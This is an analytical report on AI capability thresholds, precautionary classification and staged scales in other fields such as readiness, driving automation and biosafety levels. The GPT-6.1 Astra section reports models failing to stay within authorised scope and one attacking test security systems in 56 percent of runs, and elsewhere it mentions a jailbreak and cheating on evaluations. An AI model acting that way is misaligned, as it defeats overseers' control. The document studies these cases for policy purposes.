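A company using the weaker test does better to ignore the result and always add safeguards. Following the stronger test's result saves it 0.36 per model, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount for the better elicitation. Repeating the weaker test would help much less if both runs missed the same crossings because testers had not given the model a tool it needed.

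The starting probability that a model has crossed the threshold matters just as much. A negative result is enough to stand down only if that probability is below about 14 percent with the 70 percent test, or about 32 percent with the 90 percent test. A test that was good enough for last year's models may therefore be too weak for this year's, even if it catches the same share of crossings. This reasoning supports OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent, whose predecessors were already close to the threshold.

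The result also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent only half the harm from a crossing, they are worth adding only when the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. The 7.3 percent in the original example would fall below that threshold. Weak filters may then not be worth adding, but that doesn't make the model safe to release, so the company should also consider restricting access or delaying the release.

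### The case for acting early

Precautionary classification makes the most sense when a test can miss a dangerous ability and the harm would be hard to reverse. A company that waited for proof would often get it only after someone had caused the harm. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI's precautionary classification of ChatGPT agent for this reason and recommends the approach to other developers.

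Acting early also gives a company time to build safeguards. OpenAI modelled its cyber monitor on its earlier one for biology, and says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February 2026. With Astra, it tightened its controls 25 days before it had enough evidence to make the designation.

But needless safeguards can hinder legitimate users. In a deliberately difficult test of the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor, only about 24 percent of the model responses it flagged were harmful or high-risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that flagged tasks stop altogether for customers using the API. Some of the interrupted users will be defenders trying to fix flaws that attackers want to exploit.

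The cut-off depends on how much worse a missed crossing is than needless safeguards, which is a reason to decide on that ratio before the model exists. In the example, the company treats a missed crossing as 20 times as bad, so a 7.3 percent probability of a crossing is too high to go without the safeguards. If the company later decides that a missed crossing is only 10 times as bad, the cut-off rises to 9.1 percent and it can release the model without the safeguards, even though neither the model nor the test has changed.

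A company can commit in advance to the probability at which it will act, the evidence it will accept and the work it will stop in the meantime, even if it does not know exactly which safeguards will work. If the estimate later proves wrong, the company can change it, but outsiders can see the change and ask why.

### Mistaking a judgement for a fact

People easily forget that a classification was precautionary. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". But according to Goldman, OpenAI said in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence the model could fully automate cyberattacks. The safeguards may be the same either way, but the two statements make different claims about the model.

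This difference matters when the levels are used to measure progress. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it could no longer rule out that level of ability. It designated a model as Critical on 1 September, almost seven months later, when it was convinced that the model had the ability. By the same standard used for High, OpenAI reached Critical after six months, when it could no longer rule that level out. Neither interval measures how long the models took to acquire the abilities.

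Developers can avoid most of this confusion by publishing a level's status with its name, in a short label such as "High, precautionary". OpenAI's system cards already contain this information, but news reports and later summaries often leave it out.

### Comfort just below the line

A threshold can also make a model that falls just short of it look safer than it is. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* called that model very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". The *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* gave the next model the same rating. OpenAI later explained that this model had lacked the required consistency.

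On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI links to consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored only three percentage points below GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.3-Codex improved more in the simulated attacks, but an organisation that defended itself against that model and ignored GPT-5.2-Codex would have put too much weight on the label.

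One remedy is to set an alert threshold below the critical level, as Google does. Newman and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and that Google sped up its work on safeguards because a version released within months might reach the critical level. Some models will still fall just short of the alert threshold, but misjudging one of them is less serious because it is further from the critical level. Newman and colleagues also recommend building margins of safety into the thresholds.

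### When the threshold moves

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a 2026 rewrite, removed two commitments that could have constrained its later models. It dropped cyberattacks as a category before the company had settled on a threshold for them. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic still tests for cyber ability, but its policy no longer commits it to apply safeguards based on the results.

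Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set no level of cyber ability at which the company had to add safeguards. The timing made this omission more important. Anthropic published the policy on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. The company could still choose to add safeguards to such a model, and it may have had good reasons to want flexibility.

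The rewrite also ended the pledge to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the safety levels required a pause in training only "implicitly". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by a leader of the rewrite, argues that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the company had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

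Critics find this too generous. One of them, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic employees had told him the policy might change as the company learned more, but not that it depended on what competitors did. He argues that if the promise had been conditional all along, the policy could have said so. Anthropic's strongest defence is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its competitors continue, but that was also true when it made the promise in 2023.

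Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also criticises the loss of firm commitments, but he credits Anthropic for abandoning them openly. He thinks this is much better than breaking them silently or changing the policy just before a release. By that standard, OpenAI's clarification about long-range autonomy looks worse, because the company published it in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model whose safeguards were in dispute.

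Thresholds sometimes need to change, and Anthropic has always called its policy a "living document". A company can allow for this and still protect its commitments by applying a weaker rule only to models it has not yet begun to test, and judging the current model by the rule it had already published.

### Developers as their own judges

In all these cases, the company that built the model also decided its level. OpenAI keeps its full safeguard reports internal. Newman and colleagues contrast this with food and medicine, where manufacturers cannot be the sole judges of whether their products are safe.

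SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent, and Irregular and two government institutes tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Outside testing makes it harder for a company to overlook a dangerous ability, but the company still decides which results matter and what to do about them. For example, the UK institute could report its jailbreak, but OpenAI decided to go ahead with the launch.

Precautionary classification reduces this conflict of interest because a company that acts on doubt has less opportunity to explain away a worrying result. But the company still decides how much doubt is enough, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that it can apply a strict standard to one danger and a lenient one to another. Newman and colleagues therefore want independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well as test the models.

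### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI based its next major decision on a model's behaviour rather than on a capability level. On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level less than a month earlier. Critical is the highest level in its framework, so a capability rating could not have explained why the company released one model and held back the other. The two models differed in their behaviour. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. In tests where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task, GPT-5.6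 Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Tests of behaviour are also uncertain. If a model attempts no forbidden actions in 100 independent runs, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 30,000 attempts. A developer that uses such tests to approve a release should decide in advance how many failures it will accept and how many runs it needs, as it would when testing for a dangerous capability.

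## What staged scales did in other fields

AI levels are too new to have much of a record, but engineers, managers and laboratory staff have used staged scales for decades. The useful questions about each older scale are whether anyone tested the order of its levels, whether evidence determines where something is placed on it, and whether people made better decisions because of it.

### Technology readiness levels

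Technology readiness levels rate how close a technology is to practical use on a scale from 1 to 9. According to *Technology Readiness Levels* by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, preliminary research on a basic concept is at level 1, and laboratory demonstrations are at around level 4. A technology reaches level 9 once it is part of a product that has operated successfully in its intended environment.

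The order of the levels follows largely from these definitions, since engineers must get a product's parts to work before they can operate the finished product in the field. But a level applies only to a particular use. A pump that has worked for years on ships would need new tests before use on a spacecraft, so the same pump would have a lower level there.

A technology's level depends on what engineers have demonstrated and in what surroundings. A reviewer can ask to see the records of a demonstration, which makes this rule easier to check than the OECD's "most aspects" of a level. Reviewers must still judge how closely a test site resembles a battlefield, and they can disagree. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* sets out a five-step procedure, with questions for checking whether a programme followed it. It also gives definitions from several organisations, so level 6 may not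 mean exactly the same thing everywhere.

GAO has also compared the levels with later results, which nobody appears to have done for a staged scale of AI. For *Best Practices* (1999), its auditors applied the levels to 23 technologies and looked at what happened to the products that used them. They concluded that a programme is better placed to succeed if it includes new technologies only after they have shown a high level of maturity.

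In a March 2006 review of 52 weapons programmes, GAO found that research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9 percent over first estimates in programmes that began with immature technologies, but by only 4.8 percent in those that began with mature ones. A year later, it found average increases of 32.3 percent and 2.6 percent.

The gap is large, but immature technology may not explain all of it. Officials probably choose untried technologies for their most ambitious projects, which might overrun anyway. One disaster can also greatly raise an average. If nine programmes overran by 5 percent and a tenth by 304 percent, the average would be 34.9 percent. Because GAO repeats its review every year and weapons take many years to develop, the 2006 and 2007 figures probably cover many of the same programmes. The comparison is also only between mature and immature technologies, so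 it gives no reason to think that a technology at level 5 will cause smaller overruns than one at level 4.

Readiness levels miss some common causes of failure because each one describes a single technology. Two devices that work well separately may interfere with each other when engineers combine them. So besides technology readiness, GAO checks whether the design is stable at the design review and whether production processes are under control when production starts.

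The evidence that decisions improved is much weaker. In 2007, GAO found that only 16 percent of the systems it assessed had fully mature technologies when development began. In 2008, it found that none of the 72 programmes it assessed had met its standards for technology, design and production at the critical points.

The problem has continued. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports GAO's finding that, between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered a fast-track route with immature technologies. The route is meant to produce a prototype or a usable capability within two to five years, yet some of the technologies were below level 3, the proof-of-concept stage. Officials can know that a technology is immature and still go ahead, perhaps because they consider the weapon urgent. Ratings that predict trouble will do little to prevent it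 unless someone with authority has to act on them.

### Nolan's stages of computing growth

In 1973, the management researcher Richard Nolan proposed that organisations pass through the same stages as they adopt computers. His first version had four stages, and he later added two. In the first stage, initiation, an organisation uses computers in a few areas, mainly to cut costs. In the second, contagion, computer use spreads rapidly between departments. In the third, control, managers respond to uncontrolled spending. Nolan also gave benchmarks for recognising each stage, including an organisation's technology and its users' awareness of computing.

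On a strict reading of the model, the benchmarks should advance together, so an organisation with stage 5 technology and stage 2 users does not clearly fit any stage.

In *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth*, Drury (1983) tested Nolan's stage model with data on its benchmarks. The full set of benchmarks did not support the stages, but individual benchmarks were related to various issues in managing computing. A manager might therefore learn something useful from a single benchmark, such as user awareness, without assigning the organisation to a stage.

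In *A critique of the stage hypothesis*, Benbasat and colleagues (1984) reviewed seven empirical studies from the previous six years that had tested hypotheses derived from the model. They concluded that the evidence cast considerable doubt on the stages as an explanation of how computing grows in organisations.

King and Kraemer (1983), in *Evolution and Organizational Information Systems*, examined the model's logic as well as the evidence for it. They argued that it was difficult to test and did not explain well why particular changes happen. The only test was to wait and see whether its predictions came true, and so far they had not. In the 1984 journal version, they called the model "evolutionistic", meaning that it assumes growth has a direction and leads to a final state. Supporters of such a theory can always reply that an organisation which breaks the sequence will return to it later.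 OpenAI's five stages, which lead toward AI that does the work of an organisation, are open to the same criticism.

Some evidence supported the model. In *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems*, a field study of computer users and managers, Mahmood and Becker (1985) found a significant relationship between Nolan's benchmarks and users' satisfaction, although the individual benchmarks were weak predictors. But this does not show that organisations move through the stages in order, because well-run organisations may simply do better on the benchmarks and have happier users.

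The model stayed influential despite the criticism. Watkins's *Analysing Stages of IT Development* lists several later researchers who built their own stage models on it, even though evidence for a consistent set of stages was lacking. Watkins relays one explanation, that nobody else had offered an explicit model of how an organisation's computing function develops over time. Managers who want a forecast may accept a doubtful one if they have no other.

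None of this shows that the stages led to better decisions, and they could have led to worse ones. A manager who believed that every organisation must go through the contagion stage might tolerate waste that a proper budget would prevent. King and Kraemer still considered the model useful for organising one's thinking about change in computing. Managers can use it that way, as a list of things to examine, without assuming that their organisation will follow the sequence.

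### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, defines six levels of driving automation by how a person and a system divide the work:

- At level 0, the person does all the driving.
- At level 1, the system controls either steering or speed while the driver supervises.
- At level 2, the system controls both, and the driver still supervises.
- At level 3, the system drives under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction.
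- At level 4, the system drives under defined conditions and can reach safety without a person's help.
- At level 5, the system can drive wherever and whenever a person could.

SAE claims less for these levels than many people assume. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes them as nominal, not ordinal, and states that level 4 is not "better" than level 3. The numbers do not rank systems by merit or by how advanced they are, or predict the order in which companies will introduce them. This is perhaps too modest, because the person does have less and less to do from level 0 to level 5.

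A higher level can require less technical ability than a lower one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, because the track keeps other traffic out of their way. Driving at level 3 on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder. SAE therefore says that accurately describing a system at levels 1 to 4 requires both its level and its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for.

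A single car can also have features at several levels, such as level 1 cruise control, a level 3 system for traffic jams and level 4 automated parking. The level applies to whichever feature is in use. Calling this "a level 4 car" would be misleading, because the parking feature cannot drive it on a motorway.

SAE also says that no practical set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level according to how the feature is meant to work and what the person is meant to do, so the level is not evidence of how often the system fails. A level 5 feature that cannot handle a particular road does not automatically drop to level 4.

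Carmakers and the public have used the levels more loosely. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the revised standard, an SAE representative says the standard is an engineering document not really aimed at the general public. The interviewer mentions an unofficial "Level 2-Plus", although the standard rules out fractional levels because they make it less clear who must do what. A driver who takes "plus" to mean "nearly level 3" might stop watching the road. In the September 2026 edition, SAE International rewrote the short descriptions to make the differences between levels clearer, and most now state what the driver must do. The new edition also states that it is not a safety standard.

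Governments can still use the levels to decide which vehicles a safety rule covers. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) reports that a new Chinese standard will apply to level 3 and 4 systems from 1 July 2027. These systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. Manufacturers must test them in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and the approval process includes confirmatory tests and a review of the safety case. The level determines which systems need this evidence, but a high level is not enough for a system to pass.

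This arrangement gives manufacturers a reason to stay at level 2. SAE's levels depend partly on the instructions to the user, so a company might keep a capable system outside the rule by telling drivers to supervise it. SAE warns against classifying a test vehicle this way if the company intends the finished product to drive without supervision, but outsiders cannot easily check that intention. Level 2 systems were already in 70.5 percent of passenger vehicles, according to Chinese government figures released in July 2026. The standard has not yet taken effect, so there is no record of whether it makes roads safer.

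### Military levels of autonomy

In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, was written by a task force that reviewed many of the department's own studies of such levels. The task force concluded that the levels were not particularly helpful to designers and were counterproductive because they drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together.

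The task force also objected that a single level can't describe a whole system, because the system can be at several levels at once. A drone might follow its route automatically while one person controls its camera and another decides whether to change the mission. The division of work may also change during the flight, for example if the drone can land by itself but needs a person to guide it through an unexpected storm.

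The Board proposed examining each design from three points of view instead of using levels. The first is how tasks are divided between the computer and people in different roles, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. The second is how that division changes during a mission. The third is what designers give up to gain a particular benefit. For example, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may perform badly in unexpected ones. The Board argued that designers make such trade-offs anyway, often without noticing, and that the results can include higher staffing costs and avoidable deaths.

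This advice is informed, but it was not based on a controlled test. The task force linked friendly-fire deaths and unsustainable staffing costs to poorly designed autonomous systems, but neither shows how much harm the use of levels caused. There is also no good evidence that the replacement worked better. Bornstein (2015) repeated the Board's advice in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a briefing to industry. The briefing shows that the department's specialists had noticed the advice, but not that they designed better systems as a result.

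SAE avoids part of the Board's objection by assigning a level to the feature in use rather than to the whole vehicle. An AI company could likewise assign an autonomy level to each kind of action an agent takes. An agent might search files without asking anyone but need permission to delete one, and a separate level for each action would describe the agent better than an average of the two.

### Biosafety levels and risk groups

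Biosafety uses two scales that people easily confuse because both run from 1 to 4. Risk groups classify organisms, mainly by how serious a disease they cause and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. Biosafety levels describe a laboratory's working practices, safety equipment and building. An organism in risk group 3 does not always require a level 3 laboratory.

HIV shows that an organism's risk group does not by itself determine the biosafety level. US guidelines put the virus in risk group 3, but they recommend biosafety level 2 for handling patients' blood samples. Researchers who work with concentrated virus should add level 3 practices and equipment, and anyone producing it on an industrial scale needs a level 3 facility. The precautions differ because the amount of virus and the chance of exposure differ.

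A risk assessment connects the two scales. The assessors start with the risk group, then consider how the organism spreads, how large a dose causes infection, and whether anyone has modified it. They also consider the training and health of the staff and the planned work, since a procedure that sprays fine droplets into the air can be more dangerous than one that keeps the organism in a sealed tube. They may then choose a biosafety level higher or lower than the risk group number.

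The biosafety levels are ordered mostly by design, because each level builds on the precautions of the one below. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a laboratory has the required equipment, but it is harder to show how many infections the levels prevent. A direct test would compare laboratories doing the same work with different degrees of protection, which would be unethical for the most dangerous organisms.

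Anthropic's AI Safety Levels also grade protections. The equivalent risk assessment for an AI model would start with its measured abilities, then cover who can use it, which tools it has and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Two companies could then reasonably choose different protections for equally capable models.

### What carries over to AI

Readiness levels have the strongest record of these scales, probably for two reasons. Engineers have to show that a particular technology works in particular surroundings, which reviewers can check, and auditors could compare the levels with costs the government had already recorded. The driving and biosafety scales are useful largely because they are narrow. One describes who does the driving and the other describes how a laboratory protects people, and neither is presented as a complete measure of danger. These explanations are tentative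 because there are so few scales and so little evidence about outcomes.

Readiness levels give a technology credit only for what engineers have demonstrated. A hospital can safely apply this rule when deciding whether to buy an AI system, because an untested system would stay at a low level. The rule works badly for a regulator looking for dangerous abilities, because a model may have abilities that nobody has demonstrated. When tests are weak, the regulator needs to presume that a dangerous ability is present until it is ruled out, as in OpenAI's precautionary classifications.

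SAE relies on the manufacturer to assign a vehicle's level. This approach also works for AI autonomy levels, but not for capability levels. A carmaker knows what role it has designed for the driver, and the developer of an AI agent knows which permissions it has granted. But developers do not choose each of a model's abilities and may discover some only after release, so their intentions are weak evidence of what the model can do.

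The risk groups of familiar organisms are based on recorded infections, and a new AI model has no such history. A newly modified organism is a closer comparison, because assessors have to reason from its relatives and allow for surprises. But a model is harder to assess than a modified organism, because users can give it new tools after its assessment. GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses show how much difference the surrounding software can make. Assessors would need to revisit a model's level when its tools improve, even if the model stays the same.

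AI also changes too quickly for a study like GAO's, whose auditors could follow weapons programmes for years. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, the newest models at the end of a two-year study of harm could complete tasks 64 times as long as the newest models could at the start. The results might come too late to guide decisions about those later models. Researchers could learn sooner by comparing levels with outcomes that appear within weeks, such as how often people have to correct an agent's work or how often a monitor blocks its actions.

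## What could replace or repair a single scale

A regulator who finds a single level too crude could use a profile, which scores a model on many abilities separately, or a continuous measure, which replaces the steps with a quantity such as hours. A permission level instead grades what an agent is allowed to do, which can be much less than it is able to do. The regulator can also keep the stages and require better evidence for each one.

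### Profiles of task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) grade tasks and models on the same 18 scales in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Ten simple sums, for example, are harder to get entirely right than one but require no more mathematical ability.

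Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels from 0, where a task does not need the ability, to 5 and above. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper under the same title, give the example of a classic psychology puzzle. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader must work out where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

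GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also graded a sample, and agreement between GPT-4o's grades and their consensus grades averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

Fifteen language models then answered the questions. To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate against the demand level. At level 3 for logical reasoning, for example, they count only questions whose other demands are no higher than 3, so that a failure is less likely to come from some other weakness. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 fails about half of the questions at level 4.

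Profiles can explain results that look contradictory. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark that requires little reasoning, and 13.3 percent on OlymMATH Hard, which requires a great deal. The model also scored slightly lower on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, than on the easier version of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less reasoning, but the model did worse on it because it also requires scientific knowledge.

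An invented example shows what an average would hide. Two models have these abilities, and a hospital is considering them for two jobs:

| Scale | Model X | Model Y | Demand of job 1: checking drug doses | Demand of job 2: planning staff rotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Attention | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Applied science | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
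| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | | |

Suppose the chance of success on the hardest demand follows the Rasch curve, with one level as its unit. On the drug doses, model X is two levels short in applied science and would succeed about 12 percent of the time. Model Y is one level above the demand and would succeed about 73 percent of the time. On the rotas, where logical reasoning matters most, X would succeed 50 percent of the time and Y 27 percent. The models' averages are equal, but X is better for the rotas and Y for the drug doses. Neither is good enough to check drug doses alone, since a 90 percent chance of success requires an ability about 2.2 levels above the demand.

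To predict success on new questions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical program for each model. The program learns from the demand levels of past questions which ones the model tends to answer correctly, then estimates the model's chance of success on each new question. They score these estimates with the AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, as would using the model's average score as the estimate for every question.

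| What the program had to predict | AUROC | Average error in predicted success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model trained directly on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new ones. The demand levels therefore seem to capture something that also applies to new questions, though less well as the questions become less familiar.

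Microsoft's summary for general readers, *ADeLe*, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for predictions about models such as GPT-4o. The figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks. AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct, so regulators can't infer from it that 88 in 100 forecasts will be right.

Profiles would help check the tests that companies cite as evidence. Zhou and colleagues examined whether 20 benchmarks covered a wide range of demands on the abilities they were supposed to measure while demanding little else. None did both well. For instance, the questions in a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning differed mainly in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required. A regulator could reject such a test as evidence about reasoning before any company ran it.

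The published profiles are less useful for judging the most capable models. The 15 models include OpenAI's o1 but none of the leading models of 2026, and the question set has few good questions at level 5 or above. The scales cover only text and leave out tendencies such as taking risks. GPT-4o may misjudge the demands of problems it could not solve. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since its first version and invites other researchers to help extend it.

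### Time horizons

The amount of work a question involves was one of the better predictors of success in the ADeLe tests. The ADeLe Team compares this amount to METR's time horizon, which measures a similar quantity directly by timing people.

METR gives people with relevant skills a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

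chance of success = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a task takes people, α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped curve used in the Rasch model. The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50 percent.

The result is in hours, which most people understand immediately. But the number of hours depends on the people METR timed as well as on the model. Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that METR's own engineers completed tasks taken from METR's code about ten times faster than the people it recruited. A "two-hour task" could take someone who knew the software 12 minutes.

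Lewis also describes an odd effect of fitting one curve to two kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of the shortest tasks, and counting those failures as successes lowers its 50 percent horizon by about 25 percent. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses the 50 percent mark at a shorter task length. The model's 80 percent horizon rises, as expected. A rule tied to the 50 percent horizon could therefore rate a model as less capable because it had become more reliable on short tasks.

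Time horizons are expensive to extend because it requires paying skilled people to complete increasingly long tasks. The estimate also depends on how testers treat cheating, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

### Why general capability has no unit

An increase from one hour to two adds as many minutes as an increase from ten hours to eleven, but it may not be the same increase in ability. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability shows whether it is, and that claims such as "progress is exponential" therefore depend on how researchers choose to number the scale.

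Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, a difference of 426 minutes. If minutes were equal units of ability, this one update would have been a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the update is only about 1.3 steps, compared with about 8.2 from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5. Both scales put the models in the same order and fit the same test results.

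Lewis favours the second description, though not as a measure of true ability. He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A steady rise in a model's score would then look exponential when measured in hours, and on METR's tasks he finds that each doubling corresponds to about six percentage points. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem because the assumed shape of its curve determines the distances between models.

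His objection concerns the link between a test score and the ability tested, and the link between that ability and what people care about. If both links are positive but loose, a model with a higher score is probably better. Measuring how much better would require both links to be almost exact. They are close to exact for sprinting, where a runner who takes twice as long over 100 metres is half as fast. But someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50 percent better at maths than someone who scores 4.

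The objection still leaves regulators with three options. They can require full testing of any model that scores above the last one they examined, which only requires a scale that puts models in order. They can set a fixed mark, such as 50 percent success on a named set of 8-hour tasks, because whether a model reaches it doesn't depend on how the scale is numbered. They can also plan ahead by using a trend to forecast test results, though this leaves open whether those results will matter. If a leading model has a 12-hour horizon and horizons double every four months, a 48-hour result is eight months away, and testers should start preparing longer tasks now.

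Rules about the pace of progress are harder to defend. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for AI research of five times the past trend on the Epoch index, which treats a point near the top of the index as equal to a point lower down. The index and METR's horizons both seemed to speed up in 2024. Lewis suspects that newer tests, which separate reasoning models more sharply, may have caused both changes, although he calls the evidence far from conclusive. A regulator who saw both measures speed up could mistake a shared flaw for independent confirmation.

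Lewis recommends replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones wherever possible. For cyber risk, a government could track incidents, insurance premiums and reported software flaws alongside test results. These figures have meaningful units, but many become available only after the damage has occurred.

### Sequences with a calculated difficulty

Hernández-Orallo tries to find a unit by calculating a problem's difficulty instead of timing people or comparing models. In his test, a model sees the start of a sequence and has to continue it. One sequence begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and the pattern is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy.

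The test includes a sequence only if all the fitting rules that are about as simple as the best one give the same continuation. "a, b, b, c, c" would be a poor question because two equally simple rules fit it but give different next letters. The next letter is c if each letter appears as many times as its place in the alphabet, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

Hernández-Orallo calculates the difficulty from a short description of the pattern:

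difficulty in bits = log₂(1 / probability of the description) + log₂(tokens needed to apply it)

The probability comes from a reference language model that has seen the start of the sequence, so a surprising pattern adds more bits than an obvious one. Suppose the reference model gives a description a probability of 1 in 1,024 and needs 256 tokens to work out the continuation. The difficulty is 10 + 8 = 18 bits, or a search of about 262,000 steps. A 28-bit problem would need about a thousand times as much searching.

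The method can produce problems that no current model can solve, because it starts from the pattern and works forward to the sequence. A reference model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, is enough to check them. The twelve models Hernández-Orallo tested did worse on problems with higher calculated difficulty (rank correlation −0.79). He estimates that the test can certify problems up to about 190 bits beyond the strongest of the twelve.

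A public agency could therefore write its own difficult tests without owning a leading model, and could replace the questions whenever they leaked. Stopping companies from training models for the tests would be harder. Hernández-Orallo has published his code, so a company could train a model on thousands of similar sequences and raise the model's score with little effect on its other abilities.

The bits are also less absolute than they look, because a different reference model would give the descriptions different probabilities. A problem may be easier than its rating, since nobody can be sure of having found the shortest description. Even with perfect ratings, Lewis's second link would remain weak, because a one-bit gain in continuing sequences does not imply an equal gain in skill at chemistry or hacking. The scale could help show whether models are still improving after other tests have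 become too easy, but it is a poor trigger for safeguards.

### Separating ability from permission

When the risk comes from what an agent does in its job, an operator can reduce it without settling how capable the agent is. Zheng and colleagues, whose two-scale method for ExxonMobil limits an agent's autonomy by its capability, define the levels roughly as follows:

| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what it may do |
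|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | Perform one bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined | Carry out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
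| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Run an operation under policies that people set in advance |

An agent at C4 may work at any level from A1 to A4. ExxonMobil's data engineering agent is at C4 because it can take a request to "find and fix" gaps in drilling data, diagnose the cause and start a repair. The company runs it at A3, since an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on the same records. A3 is acceptable because people can check the agent's results against the original data and reverse its repairs.

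A second system helps engineers with oil field operations, where they review about 20,000 field reports a year. Zheng and colleagues put it at C3 but limit it to A2, where it can only advise and an engineer may still catch a bad recommendation. There is no independent record to check its conclusions against, and a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

The data engineering agent also shows why assessors should grade the whole system. Each of its component agents is at C3, but together they plan and carry out work at C4. A company that assessed them separately would set the limit on autonomy too low for what the system can do, and might overlook risks that appear only when the components work together.

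Permission is a convenient trigger because the operator knows about a change before it happens. A regulator could require approval before an agent in a chemical plant moves from A3 to A4, then check the agent's software permissions and activity logs. After an accident, the operator could move the agent back to A3 without reassessing its abilities.

Limiting autonomy by capability is less convincing at the bottom of the scale. A spam filter recognises patterns, which puts it at C1, where systems may act only when a person calls them. Yet spam filters safely sort email all day without being called, because their task is narrow. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their rule does not appear to allow for this.

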